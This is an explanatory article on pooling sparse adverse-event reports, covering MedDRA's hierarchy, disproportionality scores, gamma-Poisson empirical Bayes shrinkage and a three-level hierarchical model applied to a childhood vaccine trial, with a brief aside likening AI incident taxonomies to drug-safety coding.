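# Pooling Sparse Failure Reports Across MedDRA and AI Failure Taxonomies

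## How are reports of harm coded and screened for signals?

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm. Trials before approval are usually too small and too short to reveal rare harms, so regulators and manufacturers also rely on spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected harm that clinicians, patients or companies submit outside any planned study. Regulators keep these reports in large databases, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Reporting System. Analysts search these for pairs of a product and an event that are reported together more often than expected. Such a pair may be a signal, which justifies a closer look at a possible link but does not prove one.

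The search for signals depends on counting reports by category. For medicines, the categories come from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a five-level hierarchy of medical terms. Similarly, people who track AI systems have begun to collect incidents in which a system caused or nearly caused harm, and to sort them by type of failure. Some of these categories contain very few incidents, a problem that drug safety analysts also face.

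### From a reporter's words to a place in the tree

Before MedDRA, regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan used different dictionaries, so a company that sold one drug in all three places had to convert its safety data from one dictionary to another. This took time and could distort the data. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and industry agree on common standards, sponsored MedDRA as a shared dictionary, first released in March 1999.

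Suppose a patient reports feeling "queasy" after taking a new tablet. A coder or a computer program looks for a lowest level term that matches the patient's word. These terms include everyday phrases, abbreviations and variants in word order, and each belongs to exactly one preferred term, which names a single medical concept. For "queasy", the preferred term is nausea. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, a help page for users of coding software, gives the terms above nausea in the hierarchy. The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the higher terms follow automatically because the maintainers fixed the links in advance.

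| Level | Where the "queasy" report goes | Terms at this level (version 28.1, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |
| High-level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
| High-level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,739 |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 27,163 |
| Lowest level term | The entry matching "queasy" | 90,471 |

These figures are still roughly correct. According to RegIntelHub, a newsletter on medical regulation, MedDRA version 29.0 of March 2026 added no system organ classes or high-level group terms, and September releases change only the bottom two levels.

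Most of the coding is routine. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) describes how a team in Oxford and Sydney brought data from 28 trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, into one format. The trials had recorded nearly 1.2 million adverse events in some 45,000 different wordings. A program matched what it could. At least two researchers coded each remaining term by hand, without knowing which treatment the patient had received, and settled disagreements by discussion. This gave 99% of the events a lowest level term. The rest were so vague that the team could place them only at a higher level of the tree.

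### One event, several branches

The hierarchy is not strictly a tree, because a preferred term can sit under more than one system organ class, a property known as multiaxiality. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues, 2019) traces hepatitis B up through hepatic viral infections, then hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders, to the class of hepatobiliary disorders. Because hepatitis B is also an infection, it has a second place under infections and infestations. Within any one class, a preferred term may follow only one path.

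If analysts added up all 27 classes, they would count such a term twice, so the maintainers assign each preferred term one primary class. The Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which maintains the dictionary, gives the rules in its *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024). A disease's primary class is normally the one for the part of the body where it appears. Infections, tumours and congenital conditions go to their own classes instead, so that an analyst reading a routine table sees all the infections together. Hepatitis B therefore has infections as its primary class and liver disorders as its secondary class. Analysts using a method that draws on an event's neighbours must specify which class they mean, since the neighbours of hepatitis B could be other infections or other liver disorders.

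Three classes have no such cross-links: investigations (test results), social circumstances, and surgical and medical procedures. Bousquet and colleagues point out that a clinician who sees acute kidney failure might report it as such, or as renal impairment, an abnormal blood creatinine level, or dialysis. The creatinine result belongs to investigations and dialysis belongs to procedures, so neither shares a branch with kidney failure at any level, even though all of these reports may describe the same illness.

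MedDRA's uneven groupings are intentional. The MedDRA MSSO states that the terminology "is not a taxonomy". A high-level term may group events by anatomy, pathology, physiology, cause or function, and some high-level terms are much broader than others. *SIDEKICK* (2026), which presents a database of drug effects, makes the stronger claim that MedDRA groups terms by what users expect to retrieve together and not by shared biology. This design is sensible for retrieval but is a shakier basis for a statistical method that treats neighbouring terms as alike.

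### Lists that cut across the tree

MedDRA's maintainers address the problem of scattered terms with Standardised MedDRA Queries. Each query is a list of preferred terms, taken from anywhere in the tree, that bear on one medical condition. There are about 110 queries. Analysts can often choose between a narrow search, which includes only terms that point firmly to the condition, and a broad one, which adds terms that merely suggest it. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) mentions that analysts used the query for embolic and thrombotic events to find reports of blood clots with low platelet counts after some COVID-19 vaccines.

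Experts draw up the lists by hand, which is slow, and Bousquet and colleagues note that two panels given the same topic could well choose different terms. The existing queries also leave some safety topics uncovered.

The FDA's Office of New Drugs, which reviews trial data before approval, wanted groupings closer to its own work, so it wrote 104. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of these lists on 459 late-stage trials. For 93% of the narrow lists, patients on drugs already known to cause the event had it more often than patients in the control groups. This is a weak test because any excess counted as success, and it did not compare the lists with single preferred terms.

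### A dictionary that keeps changing

New versions of MedDRA appear every 1 March and 1 September. March releases may rearrange the upper levels as well as the lower ones. Users submit change requests, and medical officers at the maintenance organisation decide on them. According to RegIntelHub, they processed 1,380 requests for version 29.0 and approved 1,042. The number of preferred terms has grown by about a fifth since version 20.0, which had roughly 22,500. The maintainers mark old lowest level terms as non-current instead of deleting them, so that coders stop using them but analysts can still read old data.

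New terms are sometimes needed before MedDRA's next six-monthly release. The release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and a special release the following month added 68. O'Hare and colleagues report that terms for the infections went under a new high-level term, most diagnostic terms under investigations, and others under procedures and injuries. Some national authorities were slow to adopt the new terms.

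A MedDRA revision can change the number of reports in a category even when what happened to patients has not changed. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007), updated in March 2026, tells parties that exchange reports to coordinate the date they switch versions. Lists of terms also go out of date. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) tested a program against the FDA's lists, but the researchers first had to clean those lists because they drew on several MedDRA versions and included obsolete terms.

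### Comparing reports with reports

A database of spontaneous reports does not include people who took a product without trouble or people who had trouble but never reported it. Analysts therefore cannot calculate how often a drug causes an event. Instead, they compare reports with other reports, a method called disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance.

The comparison starts from a two-by-two table. In an invented example, drug X appears in 2,000 of a million reports and event Y in 6,000.

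| | Event Y | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 (*a*) | 1,970 (*b*) | 2,000 |
| All other products | 5,970 (*c*) | 992,030 (*d*) | 998,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 994,000 | 1,000,000 |

If drug and event were unrelated, event Y should make up the same share of drug X's reports as it does of the whole database, which is 0.6%. The expected number of reports, *E*, is then 0.6% of 2,000, or 12. In symbols, with *N* for the total number of reports:

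*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / *N*

The observed number, *O*, is the count in cell *a*. Here it is 30, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 30/12, or 2.5.

The information component (IC) puts this ratio on a logarithmic scale, after a small adjustment:

IC = log₂[(*O* + ½) / (*E* + ½)]

An IC of 0 means the number of reports matches the expected number, and each increase of 1 doubles the adjusted ratio. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts hardly changes the ratio when the counts are large, but pulls it towards 1 when they are small, which is a simple form of shrinkage. In the example, the IC is log₂(30.5/12.5), or about 1.29.

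An analyst also needs to know how far chance could have moved this figure. The usual method gives the true ratio a gamma distribution with shape *O* + ½ and rate *E* + ½. The interval for the IC is the middle 95% of that distribution, converted to the logarithmic scale. For drug X and event Y, its lower end is about 0.7. The usual rule raises an alert when the lower end exceeds zero, so this pair raises one.

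A rarer event, Z, appears in 250 of the million reports. Drug X should account for 0.5 of them, and two reports have come in. The ratio is 2/0.5, or 4, which looks worse than the 2.5 for event Y but is very uncertain because it rests on two reports. The exact 95% limits come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. The lower limit is 0.24, the average count at which two or more reports would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 7.22, the average count at which two or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by the expected 0.5 gives a range for the ratio of about 0.5 to 14, so the two reports are compatible with the drug halving the reporting of the event or multiplying it fourteenfold.

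The IC for this pair is log₂(2.5/1), or 1.32, almost the same as for event Y. But its interval runs from about −1.3 to 2.7, so there is no alert. An alert would not be justified on this evidence alone, because when the expected count is 0.5, chance produces two or more reports about 9% of the time. Among a thousand such pairs with no real harm, about ninety would have at least two reports.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by Italian and Swedish specialists, lists several other commonly used measures and their customary thresholds. Some of these thresholds require at least three reports, which would exclude event Z. The review calls the numerical result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a signal in the full sense, which also requires evidence pointing to a new causal link. Before treating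 the result as a full signal, clinicians must read the reports and check whether the link is already known. Even then, the ratio does not measure the risk to a patient.

A screening rule has to be judged both by the real problems it misses and by its false alerts, because reading reports takes time. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real problems. If a database contains 40 real problems and a rule raises 90 alerts, 30 of them correct, its sensitivity is 75% and its precision is 33%. A looser rule would probably catch some of the ten missed problems, but it would also give clinicians more false alerts to read.

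### Fine categories and broad ones

Event Z raised no alert because its category was nearly empty, and MedDRA has many narrow categories. Some separate complaints that reporters don't distinguish. In an example from Proestel and colleagues, one investigator writes "insomnia" and another describes the same complaint as "trouble falling asleep". The second report probably goes to a separate preferred term, initial insomnia, so a table of preferred terms understates how many patients slept badly. Lethargy, listlessness and fatigue fall into three different system organ classes. In 2005 guidance, the FDA had already told companies to group terms for the same phenomenon, "to avoid diluting or obscuring the true effect".

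Screening at a higher level pools sparse reports, but it can hide a drug's effect on a single event. MedDRA has 27,163 preferred terms under 1,739 high-level terms, an average of about sixteen each. Suppose event Z is one of sixteen equally rare events under one high-level term, and no report mentions more than one of them. The expected count for the group is 8. If drug X quadruples the reporting of all sixteen events, the group receives 32 reports, which produces a clear alert. If it quadruples the reporting of event Z alone, the group receives nine or ten, and the ratio of about 1.2 is too low to draw attention. An average high-level group term contains about eighty preferred terms, and at that level the same effect would raise the ratio to only 1.04.

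Real MedDRA groups are often mixed in this way. Proestel and colleagues show that an analyst needs at least two high-level terms to collect all the reports of abdominal pain, and one of those terms also contains hiccups and breath odour, even though a drug that causes abdominal pain isn't particularly likely to cause hiccups.

Fine categories are specific but contain few reports. Merging them into broader ones puts more reports in each category but mixes unlike events. The best level for screening is partly an empirical question and may differ between branches. Partial pooling is an alternative to choosing a single level. It keeps the fine categories but estimates each from a weighted mix of its own reports and those of neighbouring categories.

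## How does pooling related categories steady an estimate built on a few reports?

Event Z, the rare event in the earlier example, has two reports with drug X against an expected 0.5. This ratio of 4 could reflect a serious harm or no harm. Suppose event Z has five siblings, which are the other preferred terms under the same high-level term, and each has an expected count of 3 with drug X. The siblings have received 30 reports in total (2, 3, 5, 9 and 11) against an expected 15.

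With no pooling, the analyst ignores the siblings, and the estimate for event Z stays at 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 14. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes that all six events share one true ratio and adds up their reports. That gives 32 reports against 15.5, a ratio of about 2.1, and the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.9. But this interval is reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds, and the siblings' own ratios range from 0.7 to 3.7.

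Partial pooling treats the six ratios as different but related, so the siblings' reports count as evidence about event Z, but each counts for less than one of event Z's own reports. Statisticians call the resulting gain in precision "borrowing strength." The main difficulty is deciding how much less a sibling's report should count.

### The gamma-Poisson update

The usual model for this problem has two parts. First, if event Z's true ratio is λ, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*E*, where *E* is the expected count. Second, the analyst describes the plausible values of λ before looking at event Z's own reports. This description is the prior, and here it takes the form of a gamma distribution, written Gamma(*a*, *b*). Its mean is *a*/*b* and its variance is *a*/*b*². (These letters have nothing to do with the cells of the two-by-two table.)

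Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the observed count by the prior. Leaving out constants, the steps are:

Probability of *O* reports: λ^*O* × e^(−λ*E*)

Prior: λ^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*b*λ)

Product: λ^(*O* + *a* − 1) × e^(−(*E* + *b*)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, Gamma(*O* + *a*, *E* + *b*), known as the posterior. The whole update therefore takes two additions. The posterior mean is

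(*O* + *a*) / (*E* + *b*) = [*E* / (*E* + *b*)] × (*O* / *E*) + [*b* / (*E* + *b*)] × (*a* / *b*)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the raw ratio and the prior mean. Held and Schrödle (2010), in *Spatial Statistics for Epidemiologists*, give the same formula for disease maps, where a district with few inhabitants poses the same problem as an event with few reports.

The prior has the same effect as adding *a* reports to the observed count and *b* to the expected count. For event Z, a Gamma(4, 2) prior has a mean of 2, the siblings' average. The posterior mean is (2 + 4)/(0.5 + 2), or 2.4. It gives event Z's own ratio a weight of 0.5/2.5, or 20%, and the siblings' average 80%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.7, much narrower than the interval without pooling.

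The siblings supplied 30 reports against an expected 15, so a prior equivalent to 4 against 2 discounts their evidence by a factor of 7.5. With no discount, the formula gives the same estimate as complete pooling. The siblings also have less influence on the estimate as event Z's own data grow. If event Z reached 40 reports against an expected 10, its own ratio would get 83% of the weight and the estimate would be 3.7.

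### Shrinking towards no effect

Standard drug-safety scores already use this formula, but with a prior that uses no data on related events. The shrunken form of the IC comes from *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011). It adds half a report to both the observed and expected counts, which is equivalent to a Gamma(½, ½) prior with a mean of 1. Every estimate therefore moves towards no effect, regardless of the reports for related events.

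This kind of shrinkage is useful on its own. In *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) consider a pair with one report and an expected count of 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, and the Gamma(½, ½) prior reduces it to about 2.9. They describe this as "borrowing information from the prior distribution". The phrase is easy to misread, because the prior in their example does not draw on related events and would be the same if every one of them had a ratio of 10.

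A stronger prior centred on no effect, Gamma(4, 4), makes the contrast clearer.

| Treatment of event Z (2 reports against 0.5) | Prior | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | None | 4.0 | 0.5 to 14 |
| Weak shrinkage towards no effect, as in the IC | Gamma(½, ½) | 2.5 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Strong shrinkage towards no effect | Gamma(4, 4) | 1.3 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Partial pooling with siblings | Gamma(4, 2) | 2.4 | 0.9 to 4.7 |
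| Complete pooling with siblings | None | 2.1 | 1.4 to 2.9 |

The estimates of 1.3 and 2.4 use the same two reports, and most of the gap between them comes from the priors' different means. A Gamma(2, 2) prior, which has a mean of 1 and the same *b* as the sibling prior, gives 1.6. The rest of the gap arises because Gamma(4, 4) is also the stronger prior, with a *b* of 4 instead of 2.

Borrowing from siblings can also raise an estimate when the raw ratio is already 1 or more, which shrinkage towards 1 cannot do. For example, an event with one report when one was expected has a raw ratio of 1, and the sibling prior raises it to 5/3, or about 1.7.

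### How the spread between siblings sets the weight

The values 4 and 2 in the sibling prior come from the siblings' counts. The siblings' raw ratios differ partly by chance and partly because the drug affects some of these events more than others. The five ratios have a variance of 1.67. For Poisson counts, the variance due to chance is the mean ratio divided by the expected count, which is 2/3, or 0.67. The remaining 1.0 is the estimated variance of the true ratios.

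For a gamma distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, *b* is the mean divided by the variance, or 2, and *a* is the mean times *b*, or 4. The amount of borrowing therefore depends on how closely the siblings agree after the analyst allows for chance.

| Standard deviation of the true ratios | Prior | Weight on siblings | Estimate for event Z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gamma(16, 8) | 94% | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
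| 1 | Gamma(4, 2) | 80% | 2.4 | 0.9 to 4.7 |
| 2 | Gamma(1, 0.5) | 50% | 3.0 | 0.6 to 7.2 |

If the siblings agree closely, the lower end of event Z's interval exceeds 1 and the pair triggers an alert with only two reports of its own. Clinicians who open those two reports should know that almost all the statistical evidence comes from the siblings' reports.

How heavily a model borrows depends on how much the true risks vary, not only on how small the counts are. Held and Schrödle fitted the gamma-Poisson model to cancer deaths among men in 544 German districts between 1986 and 1990. The estimated spread of the true risks was smaller than the spread of the raw ratios by 32% for thyroid cancer (1,502 deaths), 71% for brain cancer (9,348 deaths) and 8% for lung cancer (nearly 135,000 deaths). Thyroid cancer risk seems to vary a great deal between districts, so the model kept more of the raw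 differences. Brain cancer risk varies little, so most of the raw differences were probably chance.

Pooling also adjusts a category's estimate more when it is based on fewer reports. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure had 29% more positive tests than expected, but this figure was very imprecise, so pooling reduced the excess to 3.5%. The next city's excess of 21% was much more precise and fell only to 19%, which moved that city above the first in the ranking.

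### The gamma-Poisson shrinker

The statistician William DuMouchel brought this model to drug safety in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). He used a table from the FDA's database with millions of drug-event pairs, most with a count of 0 or 1. His method, the gamma-Poisson shrinker, finds the prior that makes the counts in the whole table most probable, then uses that prior to apply Bayes' rule to each pair. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because the prior comes from the data.

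DuMouchel's prior is a mixture of two gamma distributions. Tan and colleagues explain that one distribution usually describes the great majority of pairs, with ratios near 1, and the other describes the few with strong associations. The pair's own count determines how much weight each distribution receives. The reported score is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the posterior and exponentiating the result. The FDA uses an extended version, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, because the simpler proportional reporting ratio does not adjust for small counts.

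The mixture allows the method to shrink two similar ratios by very different amounts. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* (Brown, Petronis and colleagues, 2013) applied the shrinker to four drugs, using records from about 3.4 million US health plan members. For the antifungal itraconazole, one category of pancreatic disorders had a single diagnosis and a raw ratio of 69, which the shrinker reduced to 2.2. Joint and bone infections had four diagnoses and a raw ratio of 57, which the shrinker reduced only to 19.5, because the three extra diagnoses made a strong association much more plausible than chance.

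The shrinker pulls estimates towards whatever average the data produce, although people often describe it as pulling them towards no effect, as *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) does. In a database of spontaneous reports, that average is close to 1 (no effect) because analysts calculate the expected counts from the same table, so the observed and expected totals match. Brown and colleagues instead calculated expected counts from periods when patients were not taking the drug. Their average was about 1.5, and a category with no diagnoses received a score of 1.3. They thought the most likely reason for the high average was that people who take these drugs are sicker in general, in which case the shrinker added bias to every estimate.

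DuMouchel's method borrows strength from every drug-event pair in the table. The count for one liver disorder therefore affects the estimate for the same drug's other liver disorders no more than it affects the estimate for its rashes, or for another drug's headaches. Brown and colleagues ran this shrinkage method separately at each level of a tree of diagnoses, but a category still borrowed from all the others at its level. Marshall (1991), in *Mapping Disease and Mortality Rates Using Empirical Bayes Estimators*, distinguished "global" shrinkage, which moves a district's estimate towards the overall rate, from "local" shrinkage, which moves it towards the rate in its neighbourhood. Pooling within MedDRA branches is a local method in which the dictionary's hierarchy, instead of geography, determines which categories are neighbours.

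### Too few siblings

Local borrowing can produce an imprecise prior because a branch may contain only a handful of events, whereas the millions of pairs in DuMouchel's table determine its prior very precisely.

If three reports in the example move from the sibling with eleven to the sibling with two, the counts become 5, 3, 5, 9 and 8. The total is still 30, but the variance of the five ratios falls from 1.67 to 0.67, exactly what chance alone would produce. The estimated spread of the true ratios is now zero, so the model switches to complete pooling. Event Z's interval narrows from 0.9–4.7 to 1.4–2.9, and an alert appears, even though event Z's data and the siblings' average haven't changed.

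Adding categories improves the estimate of the variance between them only gradually. With 36 Salvadoran cities, Efron and Morris estimated the variance between cities at 0.0122, but the likely values ran from 0.0040 to 0.0372, a ninefold range.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, criticise the common practice of estimating the prior once and then treating it as known. This practice ignores the uncertainty in the prior, so the intervals are too narrow. They regard DuMouchel's work as a model of how to borrow strength and accept that the shortcut did little harm there, because thousands of cells left little uncertainty about the prior. With few groups and noisy data, the intervals can be badly wrong.

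They propose a fully hierarchical model, which gives the spread its own prior and averages over all its plausible values. In the example, such a model would give some weight to each row of the table of spreads. They argue that modern computing has removed the old excuse for the shortcut. This is good advice for small branches, but five siblings provide little information about their spread, so the answer will still depend noticeably on the prior the analyst chose for it.

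### A third level

The average of a small branch is also poorly known. A third level deals with this by treating the branch averages as related, just as the second level treats the events within a branch as related.

If the averages across drug X's branches follow a Gamma(6, 6) distribution, centred on 1, a rough calculation can treat each branch's reports as a single block. The average for event Z's siblings then moves from 2 to (30 + 6)/(15 + 6), or 1.7. A smaller branch with 3 reports against 1.5 expected has the same raw average of 2, but moves to (3 + 6)/(1.5 + 6), or 1.2. If *b* stays at 2 within each branch, event Z's estimate is about 2.2 in the first branch and would be about 1.8 in the second. A full model would fit all the levels together and give the branch averages somewhat less weight than this shortcut, because the siblings differ.

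Evidence from one branch can also affect the estimates in another. If drug X raises reporting in most branches, the overall centre rises above 1, and so do the estimates in branches with hardly any reports. The model can also pool information across branches about how much siblings typically differ, which is useful where a branch has only two or three events. Three-level models of this kind have been used in clinical trials, with body systems as the branches.

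### Lower total error, larger individual errors

The case for shrinkage began with Stein's (1956) *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, which covers several unknown means, each measured once with equal precision. The usual estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Stein proved that, with three or more means, another method has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are.

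The proof holds even when the quantities are unrelated. But the gain is large only when the true values lie near the point towards which the estimates move, and it becomes negligible when they lie far from it. Grouping related categories well is a way of finding a point near the true values.

Efron and Morris tested pooling on 18 baseball players, using their batting averages after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. The method kept about 21% of each player's distance from the group average, close to the 20% weight on event Z's own ratio. Pooling cut total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved 15 of the 18 predictions.

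Stein had already pointed out that lowering the total error must increase the error for some individual means. In the worst case he considered, one unusual member of a large group accounts for about half of the remaining error. Efron and Morris deliberately included such a member, Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be an exceptional hitter. He began with an average of .400, the method predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346.

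Pooling can pull down the estimate for an unusual member of the group, which may be the one that matters to a safety monitor. Suppose drug X multiplies the reporting of event Z by 12, and six reports arrive, as that increase predicts. The sibling prior lowers the estimate from the raw ratio of 12 to (6 + 4)/(0.5 + 2) = 4, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 6.8 that excludes the true value. An alert would still appear, but a team that used the estimate to decide how urgently to act would be badly misled.

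The alert can disappear if the siblings are harmless and agree closely. With a Gamma(16, 16) prior, the same six reports give an estimate of 1.3 and an interval from 0.8 to 1.9, whereas the ordinary IC would easily have raised an alert. The prior is clearly wrong for this event, since a true ratio of 1 would produce six or more reports in only about one in 70,000 such pairs. The pooled estimates alone don't reveal this conflict, so an analyst needs to compare each count with what the prior predicts.

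The opposite error affects a harmless event among harmful siblings. Suppose event Z's true ratio is 1. With an expected count of 0.5, the most likely number of reports is zero, and the sibling prior turns zero reports into an estimate of 4/2.5, or 1.6. Zero is the fewest reports possible, so the estimate can't fall below 1.6 until the expected count grows. The sibling prior also lowers the alert threshold to three reports, from four under the IC. How such changes affect the overall rate of false alarms depends on how many harmless events have harmful siblings.

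Efron and Morris tried to protect outliers by limiting how far any estimate could move from its raw value. One version predicted .351 for Clemente, very close to the truth. But the same limit worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and finished at .316, lowering it from .244 under full shrinkage to .218. Clemente's early figure partly reflected real talent and Munson's was mostly bad luck, but no one could tell this from the 45 attempts alone. Heavy-tailed priors, which shrink large effects less, involve the same trade-off.

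### Exchangeability

Partial pooling assumes that the events' ratios are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst considers any set of values equally likely no matter which event has which value. For example, the analyst must think it just as likely that event Z has a ratio of 5 and its first sibling a ratio of 1 as the reverse.

This allows siblings' ratios to differ widely, because the model can estimate a large spread and borrow little. But it requires that the analyst have no information about which events are likely to have high ratios and which low. Clemente's case did not meet this requirement, because Efron and Morris knew his record from other seasons. An event does not meet it if earlier trials have linked it to the drug, or if the drug's mechanism makes it much more likely than its siblings.

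MedDRA's mixed groups, such as the high-level term that puts hiccups with abdominal pain, can also fail to meet this condition. The choice of class also matters for an event such as hepatitis B, because pooling it with other infections could move its estimate in the opposite direction from pooling it with other liver disorders.

Some pairs of medicine and reaction are impossible. Tan and colleagues give the example of a medicine taken by mouth and a reaction at an injection site. The count for that pair will always be zero, so it gives no information about the events the medicine could cause. If many such pairs enter the calculation, they lower the prior mean and exaggerate the spread. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend checking for excess zeros before using DuMouchel's shrinker.

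An analyst with relevant information can add it to the model. Polson and colleagues describe an extension of DuMouchel's model that includes the drug's class, the type of event and time. The ratios then need to be exchangeable only after the model accounts for these differences, a weaker condition called partial exchangeability. A simpler remedy is to remove the event that stands out and estimate it separately.

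The gamma-Poisson calculation also assumes that the siblings' counts are independent once their true ratios are fixed. But one patient's report may list nausea, vomiting and stomach pain, adding to three counts. Thirty entries among the siblings could come from only twelve patients. The calculation would then overstate how well the data support the siblings' average, and the overlap between their reports might look like agreement.

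Stein advised dividing a very large collection of quantities into natural groups and shrinking the estimates within each group, partly to avoid concentrating the error on one quantity. He had in mind groups that were still large. A narrow branch of a medical dictionary has few sibling terms from which to estimate the spread, but in a broader branch the analyst is more likely to know of differences between the terms, which makes it harder to treat them as exchangeable.

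## What did grouped models find in clinical trials?

Randomised trials allow a cleaner test of partial pooling than databases of spontaneous reports do. Investigators know how many patients took the drug, and the control group shows how often each event happens without it, so they can compare risks. Analysts of spontaneous reports can only compare the share of reports that mention each event.

But rare harms still produce very few cases, and a trial may record hundreds of types of event. If a drug affects none of 200 types tested at the usual 5% level, investigators can still expect up to ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. In *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"*, Berry (2012) objects that, under this correction, examining more events makes it harder to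 show that a drug is unsafe. He prefers to use the relations between events. If a drug seems to increase both nausea and vomiting, each finding strengthens the other, but if only nausea rises, the evidence that the drug causes it is weaker.

### Berry and Berry's three-level model

Scott Berry and Donald Berry built this reasoning into a model in 2004. Its levels are the type of event, the body system (equivalent to MedDRA's system organ class) and the whole set of body systems. Grieve sets out the steps in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*.

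The first level describes the patients. For each type of event, the model takes the number of patients in each group who had it, and compares the groups by their odds. In a vaccine trial that the Berrys analysed, 75 of 148 vaccinated children became irritable, so the odds were 75 to 73. In the control group 43 of 132 did, or 43 to 89. The odds ratio is about 2.1, and its natural logarithm is about 0.75. With *c* and *t* for the true risks in the control and treatment groups:

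log odds of *c* = γ

log odds of *t* = γ + θ

Here γ is the background level of the event and θ is the log odds ratio. A θ of zero means the drug has no effect.

The second level describes how θ varies between events in the same body system:

θ = 0, with probability π

θ ~ Normal(μ, σ²), with probability 1 − π

The first line is a point mass at zero, which expresses the belief that many events have nothing to do with the drug. A normal distribution alone can't express this because it gives zero probability to any exact value. Each body system has its own π, μ and σ².

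At the third level, the values of μ for all the body systems come from one normal distribution, and the values of π come from one beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Data on an event can therefore affect the estimates for events in other body systems, but they usually have more effect on estimates for events in the same system. Unlike the gamma-Poisson model, this model has no simple formula for the answer, so a computer draws many thousands of plausible values of θ. The share of draws above zero is the probability that the drug makes the event more likely.

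Raised siblings make an event more suspicious by lowering π, the probability of no effect, and raising μ, the typical size of an effect. To illustrate the effect of π, suppose an event's counts are four times as probable if the drug affects it as if it doesn't. When π is 0.9, the probability of an effect given those counts is (0.1 × 4)/(0.1 × 4 + 0.9), or 31%. If several siblings are raised and π falls to 0.5, the same counts give a probability of 80%.

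### The vaccine trial

*Approximate posterior inference for multiple testing using a hierarchical mixed-effect Poisson regression* (Murua and Nembot-Simo, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 296 healthy children aged 12 to 18 months. One group received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The control group received a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, then a chickenpox vaccine 42 days later. The investigators compared 40 types of event, in eight body systems, over the 42 days after the combined vaccine and the 42 days after the separate chickenpox vaccine.

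Four types reached the 5% level on Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the cases at least this unevenly. The last two columns give Grieve's probabilities of an increase.

| Event | Combined vaccine (of 148) | Control (of 132) | Fisher's *p* | Model without point mass | Model with point mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
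| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.987 | 0.52 |
| Measles- or rubella-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.976 | 0.33 |

With the point mass, only irritability has strong support. Even irritability would not have passed a Bonferroni correction, which sets the cut-off for 40 tests at 0.00125. According to Murua and Nembot-Simo, the Berrys' own analysis pointed to both diarrhoea and irritability. In Grieve's figures, diarrhoea has close to even odds, so whether it counts as a finding depends on the threshold.

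The effect of siblings is easiest to see in five events that each had two cases in the vaccine group and none in the control group. Fisher's test gives all five a *p* of 0.5. With the point mass, the model's probability of an increase is 0.34 for crying, 0.14 for fungal infection, 0.04 for eczema, 0.04 for oral thrush and 0.03 for constipation. The only other events in crying's body system are irritability and insomnia. Borrowing seems sensible here, because crying and irritability in a toddler are nearly the same complaint. But for the same reason, both entries may describe the same child, whom the model would count twice.

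Although the trial allocated children at random, the groups also differed in when they received the measles component. The vaccine group had just received it when counting began, whereas the controls had received it six weeks earlier. An excess of measles-like rash in the vaccine group is therefore unsurprising, and pooling cannot correct for the difference in timing.

### Time at risk and the choice of threshold

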